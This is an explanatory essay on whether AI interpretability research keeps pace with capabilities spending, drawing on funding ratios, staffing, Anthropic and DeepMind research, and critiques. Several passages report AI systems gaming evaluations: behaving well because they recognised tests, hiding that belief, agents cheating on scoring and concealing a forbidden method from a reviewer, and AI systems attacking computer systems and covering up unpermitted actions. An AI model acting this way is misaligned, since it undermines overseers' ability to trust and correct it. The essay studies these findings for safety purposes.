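The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in its 2022 profile of AI risk that about $50 million went towards reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while billions went towards advancing capabilities. The closest capabilities figure it found was DeepMind's expenses, around £1 billion. In dollars, that is about 26 times the safety figure, though some of DeepMind's money paid for safety research. The claim is right about the scale of the difference, but "billions" is too vague to give a ratio that can be tracked over time.

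In 2025, the foundations in the informal tally of AI safety funders gave about $535 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent $23.6 billion on research. That is roughly $1 from the foundations for every $44 of research spending. This ratio can't be compared with the earlier one to measure change since 2020, because the earlier one used a narrower definition of safety and the 2025 one leaves out Google and Meta. The $535 million also excludes the companies' own safety teams.

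The best-supported ratio is safety's share of AI papers. Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024) that an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were on safety. The estimate most likely comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's database, which put the share at about 2% for 2018 to 2023. It is accurate for that period and that very broad definition of safety, but too low for the leading machine learning conferences, where the classifier study found more than 6% in 2025. It also isn't a ratio of safety to capabilities research, because the other 97% to 99% of publications include many papers, such as those on medical applications and robotics, that don't make any frontier model more capable.

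## Whether the ratio shows interpretability falling behind or catching up

A ratio of staff or money compares two amounts of effort, but falling behind and catching up are about results. Economists who study research link the two with an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

progress per year = research productivity × research effort

Research progress equals effort, usually measured as the number of researchers, multiplied by productivity, the progress each of them makes in a year. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb applied this identity to several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry kept hiring researchers. Each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

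The same could happen in interpretability. In this invented example, researchers try to explain particular behaviours of current models.

| | Researchers | Explained by each | Explained in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Later year, with harder models | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Later year, with harder models and better tools | 20 | 6 | 120 |

In the second row, effort has doubled but progress is flat because each researcher gets half as much done. In the third row, progress has tripled, yet the headcount is the same as in the second. When progress is flat, researchers still add 40 explanations a year, though some of the old ones may not hold for new models.

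Nobody has measured productivity for interpretability as a whole, partly because researchers disagree about how to define a unit of progress. Arguments about the ratio are therefore mostly about productivity, or about how much progress is enough.

### The race with model intelligence

In April 2025, Amodei thought interpretability might come too late. He would bet strongly on it becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), but he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the powerful systems would arrive at least three years before the means to inspect them. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

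Amodei wanted more scientists to join the field and other companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to invest more. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, which he hoped would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to let interpretability mature. Even two years wouldn't close a three-year gap, but Amodei thought partial progress would still help, because each advance lets researchers find more of a model's problems.

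His argument is about dates. To turn it into an argument about ratios, someone has to add a premise: that the understanding people need grows along with spending on capabilities. How fast it grows makes a big difference, which a simple formula can show:

understanding needed = constant × (capabilities spending)ᵃ

The need for understanding can be modeled as proportional to capabilities spending raised to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, the need grows in proportion to spending, so interpretability falls behind when its share falls, unless its researchers become more productive. If *a* is 0, the need is fixed and only the amount of interpretability work matters. If *a* is 0.5, a company that quadruples its capabilities spending needs twice as much understanding, so an interpretability team that doubles in size keeps up even though its share has halved.

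Anthropic's estimated spending on research and training compute rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $4.4 billion in 2025, while its interpretability team grew from 17 people to perhaps 40. Suppose the amount of interpretability work needed grows in proportion to compute spending raised to the power *a*. If each researcher's productivity stayed constant, the team kept up if *a* was below about 0.75 and fell behind if it was higher.

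There are reasons to think *a* is well below 1. Paying more for scarce chips doesn't make a company's model harder to understand. Much of the company's research computing goes to trial runs, and a tool that works on one model can often be adapted for the next. There are also reasons to think *a* is higher. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, of which Anthropic had found about 30 million, and that larger models were more complicated still. New models also do new things, and Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have found that most existing techniques work poorly on long written reasoning and on models that act in complex environments.

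The value of *a* probably also depends on the aim of the research. A complete description of a model gets longer as the model grows, but checking for one specific fault, such as a hidden intention to cheat on a test, may not get much harder. The premise is therefore more plausible for the complete understanding researchers once hoped for than for the monitoring many of them now do.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

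Amodei also set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal is presumably less demanding than the full diagnostic tool he expected in the 2030s. The deadline is vague, since "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's public list of safety goals, doesn't mention the goal.

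The closest goal on the roadmap, due on 1 October 2026, was for Anthropic to use interpretability when assessing new models and to learn things from it that behavioural tests alone would miss. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions, the company had high confidence in the other parts of its assessment plan but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts. It warned that applying these techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. This warning is a more direct sign of interpretability falling behind than any staffing ratio, because it compares the speed of the research with the speed of model releases.

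Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026 while it considered which goals work best for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become "an important part" of its assessments and that all recent system cards, which describe tests of its new models, included interpretability evidence. But Anthropic had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended.

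The interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. It now puts more effort into research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Interpretability helped investigators find out what the models had been "thinking". This work is useful, but investigating an incident afterwards isn't the reliable detection that Amodei set as a goal.

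Anthropic can show that interpretability detects some problems, but showing that it detects most of them is much harder, because a team that finds 60 problems in a real model doesn't know whether there were 70 or 700. If colleagues secretly plant 100 faults in a model, the team can calculate the proportion it finds, but planted faults may be easier to detect than ones that arise in ordinary training. Without some such test, there is little basis for saying that Anthropic has met the goal.

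### Better models as tools and labour

A more optimistic argument is that capabilities spending also helps interpretability researchers. If each generation of models makes these researchers more productive, interpretability's share of total effort matters less than the absolute amount. Nanda pointed out in his December 2025 talk that researchers could now study behaviour that older models barely showed, such as recognising a test and acting differently because of it. Better models are also useful as research tools.

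Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of a model to translate its internal activity into English. The first copy turns a sample of activity, which is a list of numbers, into a written description. The second copy attempts to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training improves both copies until the descriptions contain enough information for a good reconstruction.

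This process doesn't directly reward true or readable explanations, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents given the tool also did better than the alternatives tested at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. These results are good evidence that capabilities spending can help interpretability, since AI models served as both the translator and the investigators.

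The larger test of AI labour was less closely related to interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, four agents surveyed earlier research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. These five proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results with one another. A separate program scored the trained models on test questions the agents never saw.

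For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model on an additional test that the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers had chosen, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

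An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a human researcher earned $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips used to train the models, and one researcher's eight-hour day would cost $1,200.

However, the study measured whether the agents could change a model's behaviour, and nobody asked them to explain its internal workings. The agents used interpretability mainly as a source of ideas and made no interpretability discoveries themselves. To protect models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, they combined safety training with edits to the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses a request. Human researchers had identified this pattern in 2024.

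They also relied heavily on automatic scores, which most interpretability research lacks. An explanation of a model's internals can be persuasive but wrong. Even with clear scores, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The agents usually resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier result, but a few tried to hide a forbidden method from the program reviewing their work. An agent that invents a convincing explanation of a neural network could be much harder to catch.

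An earlier experiment has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Success on that problem can also be measured, and solving it doesn't require explaining how either model works.

Capabilities researchers can use AI labour too. thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because it is easier to get feedback on what a model can do than on faults that appear only during days of independent work. If AI agents made interpretability researchers three times as productive and capabilities researchers five times as productive, interpretability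 would speed up, but its progress relative to capabilities would fall by 40%. Whether that counts as catching up depends on how much more understanding the more capable models require.

### The shortage of mentors and access

Another objection to the ratio is that the field can't make good use of more people and money, at least not quickly. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees described many talented junior candidates and too few senior researchers to supervise them. Even where money is available, each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors well, so organisations hire only people who need very little help.

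Suppose a field has 20 senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors properly, or 80 in total. If a funder pays for another 40 juniors, each senior researcher has six, and the extra spending may produce little research. Training ten more supervisors would solve the problem but would take years. The headcount would still rise by 40 as soon as the juniors were hired.

The interviews covered AI safety generally, so the shortage in interpretability could be more or less severe. MATS trains newcomers who then need jobs, so it has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Interpretability seems to depend on a few prolific mentors such as Nanda.

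A shortage of mentors is still a shortage of people, but it shows that a count should give more weight to senior researchers. Funding can help, though it takes time. A grant that keeps a promising researcher in the field for five years may eventually produce a mentor. MATS also heard that some large organisations had the capacity to grow but couldn't because management limited headcount. A larger allocation would have helped them.

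The evidence on whether AI will ease the shortage is mixed. MATS's interviewees found that senior engineers get much more from AI tools than juniors do, because they recognise badly designed code and have the AI correct it, which would make experienced people even more valuable. But Chen and colleagues found that their agents did no better when given an experienced researcher's idea to start from. The difference may come from the tasks, since an agent with an automatic score can find out that an idea is bad by trying it, while a researcher choosing what to study next year has no such score.

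Outside researchers also lack access to the internals of frontier models, which has become a bigger obstacle as important behaviour appears first in those models. They can partly work around this by training an open model to have a hidden goal or to notice when it is being tested, and then studying that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released trained versions of their translation tool for popular open models. These substitutes let more people develop methods, but only someone with access to the internals of the latest Claude or GPT model can check whether the methods work on it.

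### DeepMind's change of aims

More money and better supervision won't help much if interpretability methods don't work. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team came to doubt its methods while it was one of the best-placed groups in the field. The company's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team gave up on complete reverse-engineering as its main aim.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that reproduced a model's internal activity more accurately. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew what researchers could do with a slightly more accurate one.

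Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, expecting that a detector based on their readable features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs. This mostly proved false. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Google DeepMind reduced its work on the technique because it "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment".

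An experiment at Anthropic also influenced the team. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers compared its internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation. They subtracted the difference from the model's activity while it worked, which made it less aware of the test. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases.

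The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, and a single pair of prompts did better than the sparse autoencoders that the field had spent years on. The podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but he also reported Nanda's view that its most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In the terms of the economists' identity, effort had risen greatly while productivity on the field's original aim remained low.

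Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott had argued more generally against that aim in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A frontier model takes up terabytes, but a person needs an explanation short enough to remember. They argued that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could have built a far smaller model. A summary also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

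Their argument is convincing against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against explanations of one behaviour at a time. Anthropic's researchers explained Claude's good behaviour in tests without a complete theory of Claude, much as a meteorologist can explain a particular storm without a complete theory of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind didn't conclude that ambitious research should stop, but it called reverse-engineering one bet among several and thought an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. It wanted work that would produce useful results within about ten years, and it gave particular weight to the possibility that very powerful AI would arrive in two to five years.

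New research could still overturn this pessimism. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that researchers had misread the evidence that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's activity in one direction, positive or negative) have one main job. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata had once left interpretability research, pessimistic about its future, and Olah had suggested that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

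Some people at OpenAI called Cammarata's claim a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers were less impressed. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi called it an important result that some people had greatly overstated. Knowing what a neuron responds to is only part of an explanation, because researchers still have to work out how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. But if other researchers confirm the claim, many months of work by Cammarata and his colleagues could raise productivity more than several years of hiring, and staffing ratios would not reflect the increase.

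### Interpretability's share of safety work

Critics have also argued that interpretability receives too much of the effort available for AI safety. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made an early version of this argument in 2023 in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He wrote it after giving a presentation and finding it hard to answer what the point of this research was. He had never seen anyone in industry use a well-known method for highlighting the parts of an image that influence a model, and he noted that most mechanistic interpretability wasn't yet meant to be useful. He admitted that these impressions weren't real arguments, then examined the ways interpretability might reduce risk.

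Hendrycks and Hiscott reached a similar conclusion from the field's record, describing the returns as "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work and millions of dollars. One method they cited, for highlighting important parts of an image, gave nearly the same results when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. They also cited a DeepMind team that spent months finding the components a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted the field to get fewer resources, and they blamed its popularity partly on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

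Their complaint and Amodei's call for more investment use different denominators. Interpretability makes up about a fifth of the technical safety staff on McAleese's list and 28% of the safety papers in the classifier study, but it is at most a few percent the size of capabilities work. Someone could consistently think that interpretability is too small relative to capabilities and too large relative to other safety research. If ten people moved from studying circuits to designing better safety tests, the ratio of interpretability to capabilities would fall, while the ratio of safety to capabilities would stay the same. Whether the move was a good idea would depend on what they could achieve in each job.

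Hendrycks and Hiscott's proposal is also less drastic than it sounds, because they are partly asking funders to move money from one kind of interpretability to another. The alternative they recommend is representation engineering, in which researchers find and change broad patterns of activity across many neurons. This work uses a model's internals, so a count that defines interpretability broadly would probably include much of it.

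Their judgement of the returns now looks too harsh. Since May 2025, interpretability researchers have uncovered misaligned behaviour that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hid during tests and helped to audit Claude Opus 4.6. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its large investment was worthwhile. The Sonnet 4.5 result depended on a very simple technique, so it supports spending on practical interpretability more than on the older attempt to describe whole models.

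Interpretability could become more valuable if other safety methods get worse. Developers can now often find out what a model is planning by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. If this continues, developers will have fewer ways to learn what a model is doing without looking inside it. So even if interpretability made up too large a share of safety work in 2023, the same share could be too small a few years later.

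Some researchers think the demand for practical results has gone too far. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls Google DeepMind's new approach "quietly broken". It proposes studying how neural networks work while accepting that nobody can say in advance how the knowledge will be useful, which is an old approach in science. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of the danger. A lie detector that recognises only a model's explicit plans to lie could pass every practical test and still miss a model that deceives people more subtly.

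The chance that basic research will prove useful later can justify some funding, but not any particular amount, because any failed project might turn out to be useful one day. Funders still have to weigh a study of circuits against, for example, a better method for supervising AI agents. They could reasonably support both and shift money as results come in, roughly as DeepMind shifted its own staff when it cut back on sparse autoencoders.
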